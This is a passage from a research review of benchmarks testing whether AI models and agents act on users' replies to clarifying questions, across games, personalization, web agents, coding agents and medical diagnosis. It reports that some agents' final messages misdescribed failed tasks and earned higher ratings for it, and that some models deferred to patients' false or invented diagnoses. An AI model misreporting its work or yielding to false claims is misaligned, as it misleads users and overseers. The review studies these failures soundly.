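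A stronger model can guess better without making better use of the replies, though. If a finished game leaves five objects possible, the stronger model may have a better idea of which one people tend to choose. Researchers could test this by changing one decisive reply in the finished game and checking whether each model's guess changes to match. Trace transfer also provides little evidence about whether models treat replies to their own questions differently. Testing that would require each model to read its own games as well as other models' games.

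Huang and colleagues describe one game that looks like a real failure to use replies. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had received useful evidence that the object was something like a bear, but it went back to candidates that didn't fit this evidence and made a wrong final guess. The researchers call this a failure to update beliefs. In these tests, a model sees its earlier questions and the replies but not its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out again at every turn which objects are still possible. The researchers chose the game to illustrate a type of mistake, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. In another of their examples, the same model kept asking about an object's material and origin despite getting one ambiguous reply after another, and drifted to the wrong object. The model's choice of questions contributed at least as much to that error as its use of the replies.

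### When no single answer is right

These tests all have a correct answer to check against, while *PrefDisco* measures how well an answer suits the person who asked. It takes problems from ten existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and assigns each to ten of 100 invented people who want things explained differently. One of them is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a percentage problem about a school party. She has 23 listed preferences of varying importance, including pictures, simple language and comparisons with gardening. The final number should be the same for everyone, but the best explanation for her might not suit an engineer.

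Each of 21 models answers under three conditions. In the first, it sees only the problem. In the second, its instructions are to find out the person's preferences before answering, in a conversation of at most five turns, and a simulated user answers its questions without volunteering anything extra. In the third, it gets the full list of preferences at the start. GPT-4.1 rates how well each answer satisfies each preference, on a scale of 1 to 5, and a weighted average gives the overall fit. The benefit of asking is then

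benefit = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of the generic answer) / (fit with the full list − fit of the generic answer)

This has the same form as Toles and colleagues' recovery score, but here the same model asks the clarifying question and gives the final answer. A negative benefit means the person would have been better off with the generic answer.

Asking made the fit worse in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%. In most of the others, it helped a little. The best result was Gemini 2.0 Flash's 40.3 on competition mathematics, so no model got halfway to what it could do with the full list. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones might well do better.

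The small benefits are weak evidence about whether the models used the replies, because the models asked only about 1.5 questions on average (the paper gives both 1.42 and 1.48). A model that learns one or two of the flower arranger's 23 preferences and follows them perfectly will still miss most of what she wants.

The negative results are more revealing, because a model that ignored the replies and gave its usual answer would have a benefit of about zero. To do worse, it has to change something that was already fine. This is also the paper's explanation, under the name over-correction. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the party problem without asking anything, its fit was 2.82 out of 5, helped by a numbered, step-by-step layout that suited the flower arranger. Its fit was lower after it asked about her preferences. It could have overreacted to something she said, but the instruction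 to ask questions could also have changed its style of answering, whatever she said. The three conditions can't distinguish these explanations.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. Models that asked more tended to fit the person better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers made them ask exactly two, four or eight questions, the fit got worse on mathematics and science problems as the number of questions rose, and improved on social reasoning.

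Adapting to the person also made models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the problems right with no preferences to consider, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking. About two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred without any conversation, probably because preferences can affect the reasoning as well as the presentation. A model that avoids algebra for the flower arranger has to solve the problem another way, and may get it wrong. Using a reply can therefore lead to a wrong answer, which is a good reason to measure fit and correctness separately.

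A follow-up, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), compares ways of choosing questions on four of the same tests. GPT-4.1 writes the final answer from the resulting user profile, whichever method is used. As in Toles and colleagues' study, which also used a separate solver, the results therefore can't show whether a model that asks questions would use the replies itself.

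*PrefDisco* already has most of what such a test would need, because ten people bring each problem to each model. Researchers could score a model's ten answers to the same problem against the flower arranger's preferences. If the model used her replies, the answer written for her should usually fit her best. If the other nine fit her just as well, asking her questions made no useful difference.

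## Do agents act on the user's replies during long tasks?

In a chat, a model usually answers right after the user's reply, but an agent may have to complete dozens of steps first. Suppose a user wants a week in Oslo, the agent asks which month, and the user says July. The agent compares flights, reads hotel pages and opens a booking form set to January. By then the conversation contains far more text from websites than from the user, and the agent still has to change the month to July.

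An agent may also have to apply the reply many times. If it follows the reply 98% of the time, and the month the user gave matters at 30 points in the task, it will finish without a slip about 55% of the time (0.98^30, assuming the slips are independent). Some slips happen even when the agent doesn't ignore the user. For example, it might search for July hotels as asked and then misread a table of dates. Either mistake can lead to the same wrong booking, so researchers have to follow each requirement through the run to find the cause.

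### Following requirements through a run

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li and colleagues gave agents 74 tasks. Of these, 38 require finding information on live websites and 36 require an action, such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer, on a replica of a real site. A simulated user played four different people, such as a retired person on a low income, rewriting each task as that person might phrase it and answering the agent's questions in character. The agent saw only this conversation. Nine models attempted each task in its original wording and in all four rewrites, for a total of 3,330 runs averaging 36.5 steps each.

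The score is the share of the original instruction's requirements that the agent met. It averaged 0.689 with the original wording and 0.441 with the rewritten requests. To find out why, a judge model labeled whether the user raised each requirement and whether the agent engaged with it, and a separate check determined whether the agent met it. Li and colleagues then assigned one main cause to each of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original wording:

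| Main cause of the lower score | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user raised but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never raised the missed requirements | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early for another reason | 9.7% |
| The agent never engaged with something the user raised | 2.1% |

In one run from the largest group, a user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. It hadn't ignored the request, since it met three of the four requirements, but the user got a list of options instead of a dinner and rated the result 2 out of 5.

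Agents could ignore replies much more often than the 2.1% figure suggests, because asking about a requirement counts as engaging with it, even if the agent never uses the reply. An agent that asked for the month, received "July" and booked January would be counted in the 59.9%, with the requirements that agents engaged with but got wrong. Under this labelling, agents were 28 times as likely to get a requirement wrong as to ignore it, but that ratio doesn't show how often they ignored replies.

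The judge also labeled nearly every requirement as engaged. Two people checked a sample in which 95.8% of requirements had that label. They agreed with 96–97% of the judge's labels, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because almost all the labels were the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "carrying what the user said through a long sequence of actions". This is plausible, but the agents also missed about 31% of the requirements when they had the original wording, so some failures probably come from ordinary difficulty with websites. An agent that misunderstood the user's reply would also count as having engaged with it.

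### What the questions achieved

Most of these requirements came from the opening request, since the agents asked only 609 questions, fewer than one for every four rewritten requests. Of these, 24% targeted a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably reasonable. On action tasks where the user wanted to review something first, agents asked questions in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, compared with only 16% of runs where the user simply wanted the agent to act.

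When a question targeted an omitted requirement, the agent later met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%) on information tasks and 14 of 20 (70%) on action tasks. These samples are small, so even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17–47% and 48–85%. The real uncertainty is larger because several models attempted the same tasks. The paper doesn't explain why there are only 53 cases when roughly 146 questions targeted omitted requirements, but several questions may have concerned the same requirement.

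For the information tasks, the best comparison is with runs that used the original wording, where agents met the same requirements 61% of the time. Getting a requirement by asking therefore seems to work about half as well as having it from the start. Agents may neglect replies, but the replies may also have been bad. Li and colleagues report that 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% conflicted with it. A fairer comparison would include only cases in which the reply supplied the omitted requirement.

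The results for action tasks are harder to interpret because most of these tasks get a single pass or fail, which is applied to every requirement. An agent that followed the user's reply but mistyped an address would also be marked as failing the requirement in the reply. There is also no figure for how often agents met omitted requirements without asking about them, so even 14 out of 20 doesn't show that the questions helped.

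Comparing runs with and without questions doesn't show whether agents act on the user's replies. On the same tasks, runs with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five. Agents also asked more often on tasks they tended to fail even with the original wording, which would make asking look less useful than it is.

### When following a reply lowers the score

To test the effect of asking more directly, Li and colleagues reran all 370 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked an average of 2.4 questions per run and took more steps, but its scores barely improved anywhere:

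| Runs | Questions optional | At least one question required |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten requests, all tasks | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| Rewritten requests, information tasks | 0.582 | 0.549 |
| Rewritten requests, action tasks | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Original wording, information tasks | 0.762 | 0.776 |
| Original wording, action tasks | 0.583 | 0.472 |

The small drop on the rewritten requests could easily be chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.042 to +0.018). It is also weak evidence that the agent ignored the replies, because the questions brought out little of the missing information. On information tasks, the share of requirements that users raised at any point fell from 0.757 to 0.740.

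The largest fall was on action tasks with the original wording, where the instruction was already complete and GPT-6 Astra didn't need to ask anything. It passed 17 of the 36 tasks instead of 21, because five passes became failures and one failure became a pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user answered with a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year for which the site had no data or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the new constraint and submitted nothing, which the checker recorded as a failure.

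The simulated user added these constraints because the researchers had prompted it to give a plausible answer to any question that the instruction didn't settle. But the checker still tested for the original instruction. For example, an agent that asks about hiring a freelancer might learn that the user wants to exchange messages first. The agent would fail the check if it held off, and pass if it ignored the reply and hired the freelancer.

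This resembles an accidental swap test, since the task stayed the same and the agent's behaviour changed in the direction of the reply. The numbers alone wouldn't establish that, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time even if requiring a question had no effect. The better evidence is that the agent's actions in those five runs fit what the user had said. But a run in which the agent ignored an added constraint would probably have passed and gone unnoticed, so the experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra can act on replies but doesn't measure how often it does.

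The same problem affects the main results. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the checker counted this as a failure.

User ratings can also be inconsistent. In one task, a simulated user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3 both stopped before sending the offer, but the user rated the DeepSeek run 2 out of 5 and the MiniMax run 5 out of 5.

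Across the benchmark, agents fully completed 646 of the rewritten requests, but only 62.7% of these got the top rating, compared with 84.1% of fully completed requests in the original wording. Simulated users believed that 56% of the 800 failed action tasks were done, a figure that fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. The agents were partly responsible for this mistake, because their final messages misdescribed the outcome in 26% of the action runs that lost points. Excluding runs in which the agent had rightly stopped, runs with inaccurate messages were rated higher than those with accurate ones (3.47 against 3.13). So an agent could fail to use a reply, report that it had used it, and get a better rating than an agent that admitted the failure.

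### Estimating the gain without sending a reply

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded when agents asked questions and estimated how much a good answer would have helped. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. They ran every combination of model, harness and task version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

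Unlike the agents in *LHAW*, which could question a simulated user, these agents never received a reply. If an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the agent's success rate on the complete version. For example, if an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeds in two out of three runs with complete information, the failed run counts as 0.67 of a success.

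| What was wrong with the request | Observed success | Estimated success with clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when the request left nothing out. The gain for missing constraints is small mainly because the agents asked few questions. They finished 77.5% of those tasks, but every finished run broke a rule that the request had left out. An agent that doesn't notice a missing rule is unlikely to ask about it.

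These estimates can't show whether agents use replies, because the method assumes that they do. It treats any question, however narrow, as if it brought back everything missing from the request. It then assumes that the agent uses this information as well as if it had been there from the start. In a real exchange, the agent might ask about the wrong thing, get a vague answer or lose track of a good one. The figures are best read as the most that these agents' questions could plausibly have gained. (Giving every agent the same imaginary reply does make the comparison between harnesses fairer, since none of them benefits from a more talkative simulated user.)

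### Coding agents with real exchanges

Several studies of coding agents show how far real exchanges fall short of that assumption. They compare how agents perform on the same tasks when information is hidden, available on request, or supplied in full.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems when it had to ask for the missing details as when it had the full report. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 54% for Llama 3.1. These percentages overstate what the replies contributed, because they include problems that the agents could solve without asking. But all six agents did significantly better with replies than without them.

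Qwen 3 Coder, the agent that searched for files the user had already named, solved 52.4% of problems when it had obtained the file locations and 55.4% when it hadn't. The first group had fewer than 100 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Failing to use the replies may have only added some steps, since the agent could find the files on its own.

The best recent comparison is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to start, then writes the software without further contact. It succeeds only if the software passes every test.

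| Agent | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | All requirements given | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Software that fails a project can still meet many of the client's individual requirements. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna's software met 38% of them when the model had no contact with the client and 83% after it asked questions. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 36% and 78%. Only the conversation with the client changed, so gains this large are strong evidence that these agents use replies over a long task.

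To see where the rest of the gap comes from, Li, Wang and colleagues made two copies of each agent after it had finished asking questions. One copy wrote the software and the other answered questions about what the client wanted. Across nine models, agents obtained about 34–54% of the hidden requirements in full. For those requirements, 82–94% of their answers were fully correct, 3–6% were wrong, and the rest were incomplete. Agents therefore seem to miss much more by not asking than by misunderstanding the replies.

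An agent can understand a requirement and still write code that doesn't meet it. In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce empty results. But its program first converted its input into a list, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared.

When the agents answered a question about a requirement correctly, their code still failed the matching tests 12% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna and 14% for GLM-5.3 Flash. When they had all the requirements from the start, their code failed to meet about 7% and 9% of them, so ordinary coding mistakes can account for more than half of these failures. That leaves perhaps 5 percentage points for requirements that an agent understood and then lost. This estimate is rough because it covers requirements from the original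 request as well as from replies, and because the copy of the agent that wrote the code was not the one that answered the questions.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) studied gaps that mostly become apparent only after work has begun. Each of its 300 coding and database tasks has three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, and an agent must resolve them all to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask.

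Missing questions could explain nearly all of this low score. Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps, and the average task had 3.8. If it found each gap independently, it would find all of them in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 40% of tasks. The close match with the actual score of 39.3% is partly luck, since gaps aren't equally easy to find, but an agent could use every reply perfectly and still score this low. Asking more may not be enough, as success levelled off with additional questions in *Asking What Matters*.

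### When information arrives during the work

Agents can perform worse when they ask questions during the work rather than beforehand. In another experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents alternate between questioning the client and writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Their scores on questions about the requirements also fell, by 13 and 22 points respectively.

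The researchers suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new requirements when questions and code are mixed together. This is plausible, and it would be a failure to use the replies. But an agent that can ask later may also start coding sooner and ask less. Lower scores on the questions fit both explanations. Comparing how many requirements the agents obtained under each arrangement would help distinguish the two.

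*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest sign that agents forget what users say. Its simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the 75 tasks when it had full instructions at the start, but 26.7% in these longer sessions. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

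A judge model then labeled the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were for requirements from earlier in the conversation that the agent never implemented, and another third were for technical mistakes. About 12% were for failures that weren't the agent's fault, because the simulated user hadn't mentioned the requirement.

This figure and the 2.1% in *PersonaCUABench* measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Raghavendra and colleagues counted a requirement as forgotten if it never made it into the code, whereas Li and colleagues counted even a question about it as engagement. The coding sessions were also much longer, at about 181 steps for Opus 4.8 and 425 for GPT-5.5, with around seven messages from the user. Many of those messages were new demands rather than answers to questions. Longer tasks may well lead to more forgetting, but the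 benchmarks differ too much for this comparison to show that.

A more direct test would repeat the user's reply just before the action it should affect. For example, an agent might book January 40 steps after the user said "July". If it books July when reminded at the booking form, it had probably lost track of the reply. If it still books January, the problem is more likely to be the form.

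## What do models do with a reply that conflicts with something else?

The right response to a conflicting reply depends on what it conflicts with. Suppose a model starts planning a winter trip to Oslo, then asks which month the user is travelling. If the user says July, the model should drop the winter plan. If the user had already written "Oslo in July" and now says January, the model should probably go with January but mention the change, and it should check before booking anything. If the user says they are going in July to see the northern lights, the model should point out that Oslo's summer nights are too bright for that.

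A model that always did what the latest reply implied would handle the winter plan well and the northern lights badly. So when a reply conflicts with something else, a big change in the output doesn't always mean the model handled the reply well.

### The model's own earlier guess

A model's guess stays in the conversation and is part of the input each time the model generates text. This may make the guess harder to drop, even though the model has no reason to favor it over what the user says.

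*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) split tasks that normally come as one complete instruction into pieces. A simulated user gave the first piece, then at most one more in each later message. In one maths problem, the user asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then says in separate messages that he paid $80,000, that he spent $50,000 on repairs and that the value rose by 150%. A model that answers after the second message has to make up a sale price and later discard it.

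Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Performance was only 5% lower when the same pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models mainly became less consistent. Over ten runs of the same task, the gap between a model's good and bad runs more than doubled, while the good runs got only about 16% worse.

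Laban and colleagues blame several habits, including answering too early and then relying too heavily on those early answers. The best support comes from a variant in which the user ended by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and restating every piece in one list. The model then had everything it gets in the single-message version, plus its own failed attempts. It still did worse, even though the scoring credited its best answer from any point in the conversation. (Hearing that it was wrong might also have thrown the model off.)

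This setup only partly tests clarifying questions. If the model asks a question, the simulated user reveals the piece of information that answers it, but if the model doesn't ask, the user reveals a piece anyway. Much of the conflicting information therefore comes without the model asking for it, and a model that asked for everything before answering would have no guess to abandon.

The models were also old; the strongest included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Newer agents still do worse when requirements arrive in stages. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate roughly halved. But those agents also forgot requirements and made technical mistakes, so the drop doesn't show that they were sticking to early guesses.

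More controlled evidence comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who wrote the model's first answer for it. The conversation asks, for example, whether chess is a sport. One copy gives the model's answer as "Yes" and the other as "No", and both then ask whether chess is physically demanding. The effect of the first answer is

coupling = log-odds of "yes" to the second question after "Yes" − log-odds after "No"

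The two conversations differ by a single token, so this is a swap test on the model's own words. Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer affected the second. Within each model, the effect depended mostly on one pattern in its internal activity, the average difference between its state after "Yes" and after "No". When Armstrong removed that pattern, at most 17% of the effect remained. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random pattern instead left at least 75% of the effect.

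Some of this consistency is reasonable. In the main version of the experiment, the model plays a person answering a survey, and someone who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it demanding. The experiment shows that earlier answers influence later ones, but because no user contradicts the model, it doesn't show that this influence would outweigh a clear reply. It does suggest that a model should ask its question before drafting an answer.

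### Questions that follow the first diagnosis

An early guess can also influence what the model asks, in which case it never gets the replies that would correct the guess. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) created simulated patients with one to four conditions at once and let models acting as doctors ask each patient up to 20 questions. The prompt told the models not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis. None of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of cases.

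Kesmen and colleagues looked for anchoring, or too much attachment to a first hypothesis, in 54 patients selected because they had a second condition as severe as the one behind their opening complaint. After each question, a fresh run of a model read the conversation so far and listed the diagnoses that the evidence supported. It listed the condition behind the opening complaint more often than the second condition, by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 points when the doctor model stopped. In 46% of consultations, the second condition never appeared before the doctor model stopped, compared with 31% for the condition behind the opening complaint.

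The fresh run had no access to the doctor model's hypotheses, so Kesmen and colleagues attribute the growing lead to the choice of questions. The growth is uncertain, though, because the lead's 95% interval is 3–13 points at the start and 2–29 points at the end. The questions in the transcript could also have hinted at what the doctor model suspected.

A second experiment gives much firmer evidence. GPT-5.6 interviewed 195 patients twice each. Every patient had two equally severe conditions, and each interview opened with symptoms of a different one. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time, a gap of 33 points (95% interval 27–38). Each condition came first in one of the two interviews, so the gap must come from the opening. Gemma-4, a smaller model, found the opening condition 58% of the time and the other 41%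 of the time.

The later replies in these interviews don't contradict the first diagnosis, because the patient has both conditions. The model has to add a second diagnosis, which should be easier than abandoning the first.

Asking the wrong questions is only part of the problem. Kesmen and colleagues ran another set of interviews in which GPT-5.6 chose from a menu of 49 questions, and the answers came straight from the patient's record. They compared its choices with those of a decision tree, a simple program that picks each question based on the previous answers. They then gave the answers to a fresh run of GPT-5.6 and to a statistical classifier trained on other patients from the same source. For patients with two conditions, these are the rates of naming exactly the right pair:

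| Answers available | GPT-5.6 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Those GPT-5.6 had asked for | 14% | 46% |
| Those the decision tree had asked for | 23% | 73% |
| The full record | 26% | 79% |

Better questions helped both the classifier and GPT-5.6. But the classifier did three times as well as GPT-5.6 with the answers GPT-5.6 had collected, so those answers contained a lot of information that GPT-5.6 didn't use. The comparison favors the classifier, which had learned from thousands of these synthetic patients how each condition presents in this dataset. Two of the seven possible conditions have nearly identical symptoms there, so general medical knowledge would not be enough to tell them apart.

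These interviews also show whether replies changed what GPT-5.6 asked next. Each patient with two conditions had a counterpart with the same opening complaint but only one of the conditions. The sets of questions GPT-5.6 asked the two patients in its first five turns had an average overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.66 for the decision tree. So GPT-5.6 adjusted its questions a little less than the tree did, and the difference was larger after seven questions.

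Asking more questions doesn't fix this. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep asking after it would have stopped, the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. A more promising approach would be to ask at least one question whose answer could show that the first diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

### Vague, off-topic and contradictory replies

If a reply doesn't settle the question, the model usually has to ask again. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and continues each one with six kinds of simulated user, which makes 6,120 short dialogues. One kind of user gives a precise reply. The others either reply vaguely ("Sort of, I guess"), go off topic, contradict themselves, say something false or refuse to answer.

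After the reply, the tested model either asks another question or answers the request. According to the benchmark, it should answer after a precise reply or a refusal and ask again after anything else. The table shows how often seven of the ten models asked again:

| Model | Precise | Vague | Off-topic | Contradictory | False | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 95% | 96% | 92% | 94% | 64% |
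| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 84% | 86% |
| o3 | 44% | 73% | 77% | 68% | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 70% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 30% | 85% | 91% | 89% | 89% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 6% | 68% | 79% | 73% | 75% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 3% | 37% | 60% | 42% | 39% | 27% |

Every model asked again more often after a contradictory reply than after a precise one, so the reply's content affected the decision. The difference was 66 points for the larger Qwen model but 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked again after nearly all the contradictory replies and also after most of the precise ones. Some of those extra questions may be reasonable, because a precise reply settles only one detail. For example, someone who says "Help me write a report" and then names the topic still hasn't said how long it should be.

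The models had the most trouble when a user declined to say more. A model should then state an assumption and continue with the task, but four of these seven asked again more than half the time.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, and increasingly so as a conversation goes on. The increase is doubtful, because the later scores almost certainly count a decision as correct only if the earlier one was correct too. Such scores would fall even if the models stayed equally good throughout. For o3, reported accuracy falls from 71.8% on the opening request to 46.1% after the first reply. But its accuracy after the first reply is 64.2% in the results by type of user, and 0.718 × 0.642 = 0.461. The same multiplication comes within a point of the reported figure for all ten models.

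Whether a model asks again is also a crude measure of how it handles a contradiction. One of the paper's examples is "It's urgent. No rush actually." The user may have changed their mind, and a model that follows the later statement has done nothing wrong. If the reply is false, such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", correcting it would be more useful than repeating the question, but the benchmark gives no credit for a correction followed by an answer.

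A swap test could measure this better by reversing the order of the two contradictory statements. If the user says "July" and then "January", the model should plan for January, and for July if the order is reversed. A model that plans for July both times is not using the order, perhaps because it defaults to summer for tourist trips. Researchers could separately record whether the model mentions the contradiction, which matters more for a hotel booking than for a packing list.

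Luo and colleagues also built a system that tracks which details are missing or in conflict, and estimates the type of user, before deciding whether to ask a question. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy after the first reply from 71% to 88%. The system chooses from the same six user types as the benchmark, so it would probably help less with real people.

### Replies that conflict with the facts

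Users are nearly always right about when they are travelling, but less reliable about what a website contains or which disease they have. Li and colleagues found that a question can draw out constraints that weren't in the original task and that a website may be unable to meet. If the user names a year for which the site has no data, the agent could stop, but it would do better to tell the user which years are available and ask whether one of them would do. Substituting another year without telling the user would mean ignoring the reply.

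Stopping is at least safe, whereas accepting a false reply can do harm. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows this with medical diagnosis. The researchers gave nine models the full description of a patient's symptoms, in 1,391 cases, and had each model rank its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted over three messages on having a particular condition, without mentioning any new symptom. These wrong beliefs included a plausible alternative diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ and a disease that doesn't exist.

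When the patient's belief was a plausible alternative, the models made it their leading diagnosis 32.1% of the time on average. Gemma-3-27B adopted an invented disease in 50.0% of conversations, and MedGemma-27B, a version of the same model trained on medical material, did so in 26.2%. The rates were much lower for the newest models, at 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.

A patient's suggestion can sway a model even when the model doesn't adopt it. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so when it changed, it usually moved to a diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had put first. On the easier of the two sets of cases, this type of pressure lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points each for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and by 32 points for the worst-affected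 model.

In one control condition, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, and the models still changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. They changed it less often with three of the four types of patient who did name a disease. With the fourth type, a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors, they changed it 85.7% of the time.

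In another control condition, the patient asked a neutral follow-up question and disputed nothing. This controls for the possibility that a diagnosis changes simply because the model has to produce it again, much as a resampling baseline controls for changes unrelated to the reply. Manoranjan and colleagues measured how often models abandoned a leading diagnosis to which they had given the highest confidence rating. MedGemma did so in 1.9% of conversations after neutral questions and in 26.7% after mild doubt, so the patient's doubt caused nearly all of its changes. After neutral questions alone, Mistral-7B abandoned 56.5% of these diagnoses, GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 19.5%, and the other seven models abandoned no more than 11.4%.

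A large change after a reply can be deference, in which the model gives way to the user, or drift, in which the output would have changed anyway. Repeated runs and neutral replies reveal drift. Deference is harder to detect with a swap test, because a model that adopts whichever disease the patient names will change its diagnosis in the expected direction every time, and so appear to use replies perfectly. To detect deference, researchers need to include replies that should change little or nothing, such as one that names an invented disease.

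These rates may not carry over to clarifying questions, because the patients in this study volunteered their beliefs instead of answering a question, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Changing a diagnosis also isn't always a mistake, since even strong models often start with the wrong one on the harder cases, and a patient's doubt could be a reasonable prompt to reconsider. But most of the patients gave no reason to favour any particular alternative.

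### How far a reply should move the model

"July" should almost completely change a packing list, while "I think I have lupus" should change a diagnosis only slightly. Bayes' rule explains the difference:

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if the possibility is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose nine in ten people who ask about Oslo are going in January and the rest in July, so the odds of July are 1 to 9. If people state the wrong month 1% of the time, the reply "July" is 99 times as likely from someone going in July as from someone going in January. The odds of July become 99 to 9, a probability of about 92%, so the model should switch to July even though it had good reason to expect January.

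Suppose a model gives a disease a 10% chance, and patients who have the disease are twice as likely to suggest it as patients who don't. After the patient suggests it, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The model should take the disease a little more seriously and perhaps ask about a symptom that would confirm it or rule it out. If the patient repeats the suggestion twice, the probability should hardly change, because people usually repeat what they believe whether or not it is true.

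Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured whether models make revisions of the right size, starting with a case where the correct answer is easy to calculate. A model sees the results of coin flips one at a time and predicts the next one. The coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. The correct probability of heads is then

(1 + number of heads so far) ÷ (2 + number of flips so far)

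This gives 4/6, or 67%, after three heads in four flips, and 76/102, or 75%, after 75 heads in 100 flips. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and those of larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A test that only measured how much the evidence changed the output would rank the overconfident models highest.

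These were older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a run of coin flips is not much like a reply. Another of the tasks is closer. A model sees one person's film ratings, works out which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts their rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones, where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the score for the type of viewer improved from 61.4 to 45.4, but the score for the predicted rating got worse, from 28.1 to 53.0. The larger model learned more about the person and then made less accurate use of it, at least in how it spread its probabilities. (The models saw only each type's average ratings, while the correct calculation used the full range, so some of the gap was unavoidable.)

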